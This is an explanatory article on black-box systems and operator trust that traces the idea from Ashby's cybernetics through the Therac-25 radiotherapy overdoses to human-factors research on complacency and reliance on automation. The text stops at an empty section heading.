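# Black-box systems and operator trust: how opacity between input and output affects safe use

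## What is a black box, and what does it mean to trust one?

A black box is a system that an observer knows only through what goes in and what comes out. The observer can press the keys or feed in the data and can see what happens next, but has no view of the steps between. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have used the idea for decades. It now comes up most often in talk of artificial intelligence, where even the people who built a system may be unable to explain a particular answer. It matters most to operators, the people who run a system or act on its output: a radiotherapy technician, a doctor reading a computer's suggested diagnosis, an office worker who hands a task to an AI agent. (An aircraft's "black box", the flight recorder, is nearly the reverse. Crash investigators open it to read what is inside.)

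Glanville, in *Darkening the Black Box*, credits the physicist James Clerk Maxwell with the original thought experiment, but the name is newer and comes from electronics. *Building the Black Box*, by Petrick, describes how cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, took the concept from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s and extended it to systems very different from circuits, such as the human brain. Most later discussion goes back to the classic statement of the idea, a chapter by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

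In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagines an engineer with a sealed box. She can apply any voltages or shocks she likes to its input terminals and observe whatever she can at its output terminals. From this, she must work out what she can about the contents. Ashby notes that the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

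All the engineer ever gets is a list of what the input and output were at each moment. Ashby calls this list the protocol, and he concludes that whatever anyone can learn about the box comes from rearranging the protocol, and nothing else does. His own example has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible output states, f, g, h and j. He gives seventeen successive entries. Sorting them by which state followed which produces this:

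| Input | Next state after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no observation | h | f |

Whenever a situation recurred, the same result followed, so the engineer can treat the box as a regular machine and predict its behavior. But one of the eight cells is empty because nobody applied β while the output was g in any of the seventeen entries, and the engineer can't fill it by studying the other seven. Trying that combination would easily fill the gap. But for a system that accepts any sentence or any X-ray image, nearly every cell is empty, and testers have to hope that the inputs they tried resemble the rest.

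Glanville distrusts even the full cells. He calls it an illusion that a box has been "whitened" when it keeps repeating its behaviour, because consistency so far doesn't guarantee consistency tomorrow. Applied strictly, this argument would rule out relying on anything, so it works better as a warning than as a rule. *A General Black Box Theory*, by the philosopher Mario Bunge (1963), develops a mathematics of inputs and responses that applies to physical, biological and social systems. Bunge called his theory "superficial" because it leaves out the structure of the box, and he built it partly to show the reach and limits of a purely external approach.

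### Black to whom?

Under this definition, a box can be closed to one observer and open to another. Ashby says explicitly that his theory is about the relation between an object and an observer, and he illustrates this with two observers of one machine. The machine does something notable only when its present input is α and an internal part is in a certain state. That part reaches the state only after an earlier input, µ. Observer One can see the internal part, so she explains the behaviour by the machine's present condition. Observer Two can't see it, but he finds that he can predict the behaviour perfectly by keeping track of earlier inputs, so he concludes that the machine has a memory. Observer One denies this. Ashby doesn't take sides, because the two are describing different systems.

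Observer Two is in the operator's position. He does fine as long as he knows which earlier inputs matter. If he doesn't, the same keystrokes will seem to work one day and fail the next.

*Science in Action*, by the sociologist Bruno Latour (1987), opens with the real case of a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris who, in 1985, switches on his Eclipse MV/8000 computer and calls it a good machine. Five years earlier, in a basement in Massachusetts, the same model was a mess of cables and chips, and dozens of engineers were trying to keep it running for more than a few seconds. The engineers had to care about every part, but only the input and output mattered to the programmer in Paris.

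Ashby says that even a bicycle is a black box, because nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold the pedal to the wheel, and a child can ride one knowing only that pushing the pedal makes it go. This seems right, and since everyone relies on black boxes every day, "it's a black box" can't be a complaint on its own. The complaint has to be that a particular person needed to see something to do a job and couldn't.

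White-box access means being able to see a system's internals, such as a program's source code or an AI model's stored numbers and running activity. Black-box testing means judging a system by its outputs alone. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as having the design documents but not the code. These in-between cases are common, and San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* defends the view that opacity itself comes in degrees.

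### Secrecy, lack of training, complexity

Opacity is the lack of usable knowledge of how a system gets from input to output. The standard division of its causes comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scores and similar sorting systems. Burrell separates deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works and the scale at which people use it.

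The simplest reason a system is a black box is secrecy. A manufacturer sells a hospital an infusion pump but keeps its software a trade secret. An AI company lets customers send questions to its model over the internet but never releases the model. Outsiders could inspect either system if its owner allowed it.

Lack of training can make a system opaque even when the information is available. A nurse with a complete printout of the pump's code would still not know why it stopped. Anyone can download an AI model whose developer has published it, but most people would see only a very large file of numbers they can't interpret.

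Some systems are too complex for even their developers to explain. A radiologist may use a program that learned to flag tumours from many labelled scans, and its programmers can't tell her why it flagged a particular scan. If an AI agent deletes a folder it should have kept, its developer may have every file involved and still be unable to explain why.

The remedies also differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a course or a hired expert makes up for lack of training. Neither does much about complexity, so a law that forces a company to publish its model may leave the public understanding it little better than before.

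It may seem odd that someone could hold every number in a machine and not understand it. The machine in question is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network first turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, x. A layer of the network multiplies that list by a table of stored numbers called weights, W, adds another stored list, b, and applies an easy rule f, such as replacing every negative number with zero:

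h = f(Wx + b)

The result, h, goes into the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Each step is simple enough to work out by hand with high-school math and some patience.

A neural network is hard to understand partly because of its size. If a network uses each of its 100 billion weights once to produce a fragment of a word, a person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need more than 3,000 years to follow the calculation. The weights are also hard to interpret because nobody chose them. Training starts them at random values, then repeatedly adjusts them all to reduce the errors on a set of examples. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the line about the dose and probably named it "dose", whereas a weight of 0.0173 in a network plays some part in a huge number of different outputs, and nobody ever had a reason for it. Researchers have found ways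 to make sense of some of the patterns inside networks, but this takes much more than having the weights.

Philosophers disagree over which of these two problems should be called opacity. Paul Humphreys, who started the discussion by writing about computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its relevant elements. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this leaves open what counts as an element. A scientist can know all the elements if they are a few large parts of the calculation, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition by asking whether anyone could check the computation by hand. Beisbart thinks that is still too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand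 why it produces its results.

His examples are climate models, but the distinction fits neural networks even better. A second computer could quickly confirm all 100 billion multiplications. The radiologist would then know that the program had calculated correctly, but she would know no more than before about whether the shadow on the scan is a tumour.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) criticizes accounts that follow Humphreys for tracing opacity to the observer's limitations, and argues that some opacity has other sources. This may be a weaker challenge than it seems to the idea that a system is a black box only relative to an observer. Beisbart suggests that when people call a system opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a human of average ability, and if a system is opaque to every human, it matters little whether the cause lies in the system or in us.

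### Trust, reliance and the habit of not looking

A system can also become a black box because it works well and people stop looking inside, even if it is neither secret nor complex. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) calls this blackboxing. He argues that once a machine runs well, its users attend only to its input and output, so the more technology succeeds, the more obscure it becomes. His example is an overhead projector in a lecture, which nobody notices until it breaks down and repairmen gather round, exposing the lens, the bulb and many other parts.

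Trusting a projector without looking inside it is harmless, because the screen goes dark when it fails. But a wrong diagnosis looks the same on a screen as a right one, so nothing prompts anyone to examine the system, and the apparently good record that put people at ease keeps growing. Even an error message may not be enough. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, had learned to dismiss the ones it showed.

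Trust is the operator's belief that the system will do what it should, while reliance is acting on its output, with or without that belief. A technician relies on a machine without trusting it if she doubts it but uses it anyway because the waiting room is full and there is no other machine. Asking people in a survey whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it at work.

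A hospital would want calibrated reliance from its staff, meaning that they follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. This is hard when an operator can't tell good outputs from bad ones. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and she accepts everything, she gets 95 correct results. If she instead overrides five outputs on instinct, and her instinct is no better than chance, she will on average reject almost five correct outputs and fix only a quarter of a wrong one, leaving about 90 correct results. Accepting everything is therefore the sensible policy for her, even though it lets every error through. To do better, she would need to know whether a particular output is likely to be wrong, and the system's average accuracy doesn't tell her that.

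Verification means showing with evidence that a system meets its requirements. An assessor, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety team, normally does this for the system as a whole. People also use the word for a separate task, checking a single output, which an operator with other duties usually does in seconds.

### What opacity is supposed to cost

A reader of Schliesser's (2026) *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* objected to worries about black boxes by listing cars, refrigerators and MRI machines among the things he uses without knowing how they work. Another reader answered that his ignorance didn't matter, because when a batch of milk spoils or a bicycle frame cracks, someone who understands pasteurisation or welding can trace the cause.

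That answer seems right. An operator can safely use a system she doesn't understand if other people can examine it for her, so the real dispute is about whether they can. Critics of relying on opaque systems argue that opacity prevents those people from examining them too. They make three claims, each about a different job.

The operator of an opaque system cannot check an output, because she sees the result but none of the steps that would let her catch a mistake. An assessor cannot verify the system, because he can fill in only some cells of Ashby's table and cannot infer the rest without knowing the mechanism. Opacity also stops investigators from learning from an accident, which is the problem Schliesser stresses most. After a plane crash, investigators have the flight recorder and often the reassembled wreckage. After an accident involving a large language model, he argues, they may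 establish that the model's output contributed and still not be confident which instruction or internal state produced it. He sees no equivalent of the flight recorder for these models. This slightly overstates the problem, since a company can store every instruction and reply, and many models also write out their reasoning as they go, though that reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

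One of the three claims can be true while another is false. For example, a hospital might be unable to check any single reading from a program but still have excellent data on how the program performed across ten thousand patients.

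## What went wrong when operators trusted the Therac-25?

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died of the effects. The operators could not check the dose, the maker's safety analysis left out the software, and the engineers who investigated the early accidents either found nothing or probably blamed the wrong part.

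In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Nancy Leveson is a computer scientist who works on software safety, and Clark Turner, then her student, was also an attorney. They could not get most of AECL's development records, so they had to infer much about how the company wrote and tested its software.

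### Two beams and one turntable

A medical accelerator treats shallow tumours with a beam of accelerated electrons. For deeper tumours, it fires the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. X-ray treatment on the Therac-25 needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment, because the X-rays passed through a "flattener", a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam and absorbed most of it. Electron mode used no flattener, and magnets swept a much weaker beam across the treatment area.

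The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which rotated the right pieces into the beam's path. A third position, field light, held a mirror and an ordinary lamp so that the operator could see where the beam would land. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, sets out the combinations roughly like this:

| | Electron treatment | X-ray treatment | Field light |
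|---|---|---|---|
| Beam energy (million electron volts) | 5 to 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Beam current | low | high | 0 |
| In the beam's path | scanning magnets | flattener | mirror |

The table shows two ways to injure a patient, both of which happened with the Therac-25. One is to run the high current while the turntable is in the electron position. The other is to turn on any beam while it is in the field-light position.

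Manufacturers had traditionally prevented this with interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action unless a safe condition is met. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits. It could run without its computer, which only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of those safeguards. The same computer both moved the turntable and checked that it had moved.

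One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code for the older Therac-6. The program ran several tasks at the same time, and they exchanged information through shared memory. Nothing guaranteed that one task would read a value before another changed it. Programmers call the resulting fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which task reaches the value first.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the events that could cause it, with a probability for each. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis. It gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. It justified neither number. Leveson and Turner conclude from the stated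 assumptions that the figures covered only hardware failures. An error close to "computer selects wrong mode" later killed two patients in Texas.

### What the operator saw

An operator positioned the patient, set the field size and the machine's angle by hand, and left the shielded room. At a terminal outside, she typed in the prescription. The computer compared her typed values with the settings in the room and displayed "verified" if they matched. This check did not measure the beam. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the case, reproduces a sample screen with "verified" beside the angles, field dimensions and accessories but not beside the dose.

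Early operators complained that entering the treatment data took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key. They could then complete the form by quickly pressing return several times.

When the computer detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which forced a complete reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P" for "proceed" to continue with the same settings, up to five times. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, the operator's manual didn't mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. Neither manual suggested that a malfunction could endanger a patient.

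The messages were also very common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, since most had nothing to do with patient safety and a technician or physicist would get the machine going again. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms," which she understood to mean that an overdose was virtually impossible.

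The operator had very little evidence to weigh against the machine. As far as she could tell, every pause she had cleared had been harmless, and her training had explained why. Her decision therefore does not seem well explained by carelessness or by automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine against other evidence.

### "No dose"

The first known overdose happened on June 3, 1985, at the Kennestone cancer centre in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman felt a red-hot sensation during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her, but the technician said this was not possible. The centre's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. The woman lost her breast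 and the use of her arm. Still phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers told him that it couldn't. The centre had disabled the printout of treatment data, so there was no paper record to check.

Seven weeks later, on July 26, a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment on the machine. Leveson and Turner give the sequence:

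1. The operator turned on the beam. After five seconds the machine shut down with an "H-tilt" error. The display showed "no dose" and "treatment pause".
2. The operator pressed "P", expecting the machine to deliver the dose this time. It shut down in the same way and again showed "no dose".
3. The operator pressed "P" three more times, with the same result each time.
4. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician examined it and found nothing wrong.

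If no dose had reached the patient, pressing "P" was right, because she still needed her treatment. She described an electric tingling in her hip. Staff treated six other people on the machine later that day. An AECL technician eventually estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

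AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position, because an error in a single switch could send the computer an ambiguous signal. Its engineers changed the design to tolerate such an error, and AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet AECL admitted in its final report on the accident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause, so it couldn't have known that the risk of another accident had fallen by that much.

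Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment, so that operators couldn't just press "P" to continue. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three. The regulators and a consultant the clinic had hired also wanted an independent device to measure the turntable's position. AECL didn't install one until after the later accidents.

In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered her chemotherapy and the slotted trays that shape the beam as possible causes. They even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. When they asked AECL, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why its machine couldn't have caused the burn and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. But AECL already knew about the injury in Hamilton, and the Kennestone patient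 had sued the company three months earlier.

The staff recorded the cause as "cause unknown". Yakima's physicist later explained that they hadn't believed in an overdose because AECL had just modified the machine, and he cited AECL's figure of five orders of magnitude. His mistake was much more defensible than the technician's "not possible" at Kennestone, because he was a trained specialist reading a technical document from the manufacturer, but it had the same effect.

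### Eight seconds in Tyler

On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth session on the Therac-25, which the center had used to treat more than 500 patients over two years. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. The operator was experienced and typed fast. She noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up to correct the letter, then hit return several times to keep the other entries. When the screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", she pressed "B" to turn on the beam.

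The Therac-25 stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. The dose monitor showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed with the treatment.

Inside the room, the patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst hit his arm. The operator couldn't see or hear any of this, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock and sent him home. The hospital physicist found the machine's calibration in order, and the centre kept treating patients with it for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about a centimetre. He died of complications five months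 later.

Two AECL engineers spent the next day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL told him that it knew of no previous overexposures. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm tested for one and found nothing. The centre put the machine back into service on April 7.

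Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, so she heard him moaning and ran in. He had seen a flash and heard a sizzling like frying eggs. He died within three weeks.

Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Neither had seen any of the code. Leveson and Turner describe how Hager and the operator kept trying until the message came up, and worked out that it depended on the speed of the correction. Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day couldn't do it until Hager told him to type faster.

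The code explains why speed mattered. Entering the prescription set off two separate jobs. One task turned the turntable to the position for the chosen mode. Another looked up the beam settings for that mode and then set a series of bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The sequence at Tyler went as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" and reached the bottom of the screen. The program marked data entry as complete and began preparing an X-ray beam.
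2. While the magnets were still moving, she went back up, changed "x" to "e", and returned to the bottom. The screen now showed the electron prescription.
3. The turntable task picked up the change and moved to the electron position.
4. The beam-setting task missed the change. The programmer had meant it to look for edits during the whole wait, but the program cleared the flag that switched on this check after the first of several delays rather than after the last.
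5. When the magnets were ready, the program saw that data entry was complete and moved on, with the turntable set for electrons and the beam still set for X-rays.

No part of the software compared the turntable's position with the beam settings before firing. Saltzer finds this omission puzzling and guesses that the programmer checked only whether the machine had obeyed each order to change something. Here the software had never given the order. The fault didn't affect edits made after the magnets had finished adjusting, so a slow typist would have been safe. The operator's skill at entering prescriptions quickly made the machine more dangerous. Engineers who hadn't entered hundreds of prescriptions were probably less likely to find the fault because they typed more slowly.

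### Why a huge dose looked like a small one

The Therac-25 measured radiation with ion chambers, which detect the electric charge that radiation frees as it passes through them. The chambers could measure a beam that the magnets had spread out. An unspread beam at X-ray current freed so much charge in such a small space that the chambers saturated, meaning they could no longer measure it properly, and their signal indicated a low dose. An AECL engineer later said that the sizzling the second Tyler patient heard was the sound of the chambers saturating. Hager's own chamber also saturated when he first measured the faulty beam, and it gave a reading of about 804 rads. He got a figure above 4,000 only after he realised this. AECL then measured 25,000.

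At Tyler, the error message and the dose reading together misled the operator. According to an AECL technician's testimony, Malfunction 54 meant that the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson notes that the company had intended such messages only for its own development work. Even if the manual had explained the code perfectly, the operator would have had to choose between "too high" and "too low", and her display showed 6 units out of 202, which suggested an underdose. She would very likely have pressed "P" anyway. She needed an instrument that still worked during an overdose much more than she needed a better manual.

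### The counter at Yakima

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. It declared the machine defective and demanded a proper plan. AECL was still revising that plan when the Yakima hospital had its second accident, on January 17, 1987.

The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads. After two small exposures to make X-ray films, the operator entered the treatment room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, and the console displayed "beam ready". When he turned on the beam, the console showed no dose and the machine paused, so he pressed "P" to resume treatment. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the films.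 By AECL's preliminary measurements, each attempt delivered about 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

This was a different fault. While the machine waited for setup to finish, a routine ran over and over, several hundred times. On each pass it was meant to mark a variable, Class3, as "not zero", which told another task to check the turntable. If Class3 was zero, that task skipped the check. The programmer marked the variable by adding 1 to it each time. But Class3 was a single byte of memory, which can hold values only from 0 to 255:

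254 → 255 → 0 → 1 → …

On every 256th pass, Class3 returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave his command at exactly that moment, and the machine fired with the turntable still in the field-light position. Saltzer thinks the programmer added 1 instead of storing a fixed value because that instruction was one byte shorter. AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed value.

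Like Ashby's second observer, the operator had almost no way to see this fault, because the screen didn't show the counter's value and the same commands in the same order were normally safe. Hager could find the Tyler fault by copying an operator's typing, but nobody at Yakima managed to reproduce the overdose by repeating the steps. AECL tested the machine and found nothing wrong, and its engineers spent a week on the hardware before they looked at the software and found the flaw.

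The symptoms at Yakima resembled those at Hamilton, where the display had also shown no dose. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same fault had probably caused both accidents. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause at Hamilton, though they say there is no way to establish which error caused that accident or the ones at Kennestone and at Yakima in 1985.

In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The FDA conceded in a memo that it couldn't find every way the software might fail. The final plan therefore added protection that did not depend on the software, including a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a sensor that showed the turntable's position. Faults in the dose system would now always suspend treatment.

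### What the hospitals could not get

The machine's user group met with AECL and the regulators in March 1987. According to Leveson and Turner, the users raised the lack of independent software evaluation and of a printed audit trail, a stored record from which someone could reconstruct a fault. They also asked for the source code. AECL's quality assurance manager replied that the computer had too little memory for an audit trail and that users would not get the code. He said independent evaluation "might not be possible", and that two outside experts had reviewed the software but he couldn't provide their names.

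The lack of an audit trail might have mattered more than the code. Without one, an investigator can't tell whether a sensor gave wrong information, the software gave a wrong command, or a motor failed briefly on its own, so any software error can look like a brief hardware failure. This is how a switch was blamed for the Hamilton accident, although nobody had found anything wrong with it.

The hospitals also lacked a list of previous accidents. US law then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and a congressional audit office found that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Each clinic therefore knew only its own record, which looked excellent, and what AECL chose to pass on. If Yakima's physicist had known in January 1986 about the burns at Kennestone and Hamilton, he would have had good reason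 to doubt AECL's claim that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, even without understanding the software.

### How much did opacity explain?

AECL's role makes it hard to blame the accidents mainly on a black box. The company owned the source code, yet it was more certain than anyone else that the machine was safe. Its quality manager testified that AECL had found "cursor up" problems at two clinics in 1985 and believed each time that it had fixed them, though nobody can tell whether they were related to the Tyler accidents. Access to a system's internals helps only if somebody studies them, and AECL hadn't done so. The hospitals didn't have that access because of what Burrell calls secrecy.

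The Therac-20 provides even better evidence because it comes close to a natural experiment. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. For years, its fuses and circuit breakers had tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, and then the machine had worked normally for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the same software bug. Nobody was hurt, because independent circuits on the Therac-20 monitored the beam and kept it from turning on when the bug occurred.

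The users of the Therac-20 hadn't known about the bug either, and the difference in outcome came from the hardware. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is hard to see how any of those differences would have kept the patients in Chicago safe without the protective circuits. The circuits also made the hidden fault visible, although it took years for somebody to ask why the fuses kept blowing.

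Reading the code would not have settled whether the software was safe either. AECL eventually hired an outside consultant to inspect its most dangerous parts. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to the 1993 paper, reports that the inspection found no path through the code that would make the functions controlling beam scanning and energy malfunction. But the code was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection couldn't provide high confidence in that result. Even with full access to the code, AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions so that safety didn't depend on the software being correct.

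Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue", and the April accident at Tyler supports them. The first burst came before any message, and the patient died even though the operator ran to him instead of pressing "P". The interface matters more for the repeat doses. At Yakima in 1987, the second attempt roughly doubled what the patient received, by AECL's figures, and at Hamilton the operator pressed "P" four times. Blocking restarts after a dose fault wouldn't have prevented these accidents, but it could have made them less severe.

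Their own list of contributing causes begins with AECL's management, which had no procedure for following up reports of accidents. They also blame overconfidence in software and the removal of hardware interlocks, what they presume was poor software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments. They warn against treating any one bug as the cause, since complex software will always contain another. Leveson later added a confusion between reliability and safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as proof that it was safe. (How much a run of successes can prove is a statistical question in its own right.)

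Saltzer notes in the machine's favour that it presumably treated several thousand patients successfully while injuring six, and that a person who would otherwise die within a year might well accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal dose. This is a fair argument against withdrawing every machine at the first sign of trouble, but a weak defence of AECL, which could have provided the same treatment with an independent turntable sensor months before the Tyler accidents, as the Canadian regulators had asked.

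Opacity did more to prolong the series of overdoses than to cause it. A programming error and a missing interlock were enough to cause the first. Five more followed over the next nineteen months, while hospitals that couldn't examine the machine themselves relied on assurances from a manufacturer that hadn't investigated it properly.

### Thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) returns to the case and reports that audit trails are now common and that the memory shortage AECL cited is gone. The new difficulty is the volume of data. Aircraft, for example, record so much that engineers often spot a dangerous trend only after something serious has happened.

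She finds less progress elsewhere. Engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and where they keep hardware backups, software often controls them. Companies still reuse old software, assuming that years of use have made it safe, although the Therac-20's bug became lethal only in the Therac-25, which lacked the earlier machine's protective circuits. She praises the FDA's original response but calls its later follow-through weak.

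Leveson's harshest criticism is of risk numbers like those in AECL's fault tree. In every software accident she has studied or helped to investigate over 30 years, someone had used a probability estimate to convince decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. This evidence is one-sided, because investigators don't get called to the systems whose estimates turned out fine. Leveson also points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars such estimates and accepts only verifiable evidence. Before the programme began, the Navy had been losing about one submarine every three years. In the next 54 years, it lost none of the submarines in the programme. But a safety programme changes many things at once, so the ban on estimates may not explain most of the improvement.

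The Therac-25's software errors, a forgotten flag and an overflowing counter, were also less typical than the machine's fame suggests. Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning the program does what its designers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. The treatment of operators was much more common. In some later radiotherapy accidents, operators couldn't see an error message or couldn't react to it, and they took the blame for what Leveson considers design faults.

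## How do people come to rely on a system they cannot see into?

The Therac-25's operators judged it by how it had behaved and by what other people had told them about it, as most people do with most machines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, examined this habit first in pilots and plant operators and more recently in doctors who use AI.

### What trust rests on

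Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, draw together research on trust between people and on trust in machines. They sort what a person might know about a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliably it has done what the operator needed. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. A driver might trust a navigation system because it has got her home before, because she knows it uses live traffic reports, or because its maker designed it for this kind of trip.

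An operator who cannot see into a system can't base her trust on how it works. She still has its record and the maker's description, and she can guess at the rest. A radiologist who has watched a program find many tumours may suppose that it looks for the same features she does. If she is wrong, she may never find out. Lee and See also report that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis and steadier when it has several. An operator who knows only the record has little reason to keep trusting a system after a bad week, because she can't tell whether the cause was a temporary fault or a fundamental one.

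People seem to rely heavily on a system's track record. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had operators run a simulated industrial process and found that their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. On the first day, however, operators have no track record to judge. Muir had expected trust in a machine to grow as it often does between people, starting with predictability and ending in faith. According to Lee and See, the experiments showed that trust could also develop in the reverse order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a lot of faith in it and only later formed a view of how predictable it was. People who are new to a black box may therefore be relying mostly on whoever wrote its manual.

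Whether people use a machine depends only partly on trust. In one study that Lee and See describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. This makes sense, since a driver who is lost has nothing better to follow. But it also means people may rely most on a system when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

### Why people stop checking

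In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't step in, and the ship ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call such overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without thinking about the people who will work alongside the machine.

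Lee and See explain misuse partly as a feedback loop. An operator who relies on a system sees it work, so she trusts it more and checks it less. She then misses some of its faults, and her trust can keep growing while they continue. If 5 of a system's 100 outputs are wrong and she checks 10 at random, there is nearly a 60% chance that she finds no errors. Distrust can also sustain itself, because someone who never uses a system never sees it succeed. As a result, two people who start with slightly different opinions of the same machine can diverge until one uses it for everything and the other doesn't use it at all.

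Trust also lags behind events. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the lag fairly well. In its simplest form, this is

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is the operator's trust, C is the trust that the system's current capability would justify, and τ sets how slowly trust catches up. After a time τ, about 63% of the gap has closed. A model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation in one set of experiments. An operator will therefore go on trusting a system for a while after it gets worse, even if she can see the results. With a program that misses tumours, she may not see them for years.

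Poor monitoring of a reliable machine is usually called complacency. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to watch highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. To check whether this was because the participants were inexperienced and the failures unrealistically frequent, researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and rare faults, and got the same pattern. In a simulated flight, handing the monitoring job back to the person for ten minutes substantially improved the detection of later failures.

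"Complacency" suggests a character flaw, which may be unfair. Moray, one of the researchers behind the trust experiments, has argued that an operator who misses the occasional failure may be balancing the time spent checking against the chance of a fault about as well as anyone could. This is a good defence of an operator who knows how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure would do, but the operator of an opaque system often has to guess at both. Attitudes are also a poor guide to how well people monitor a machine. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for low scorers.

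### Following wrong advice

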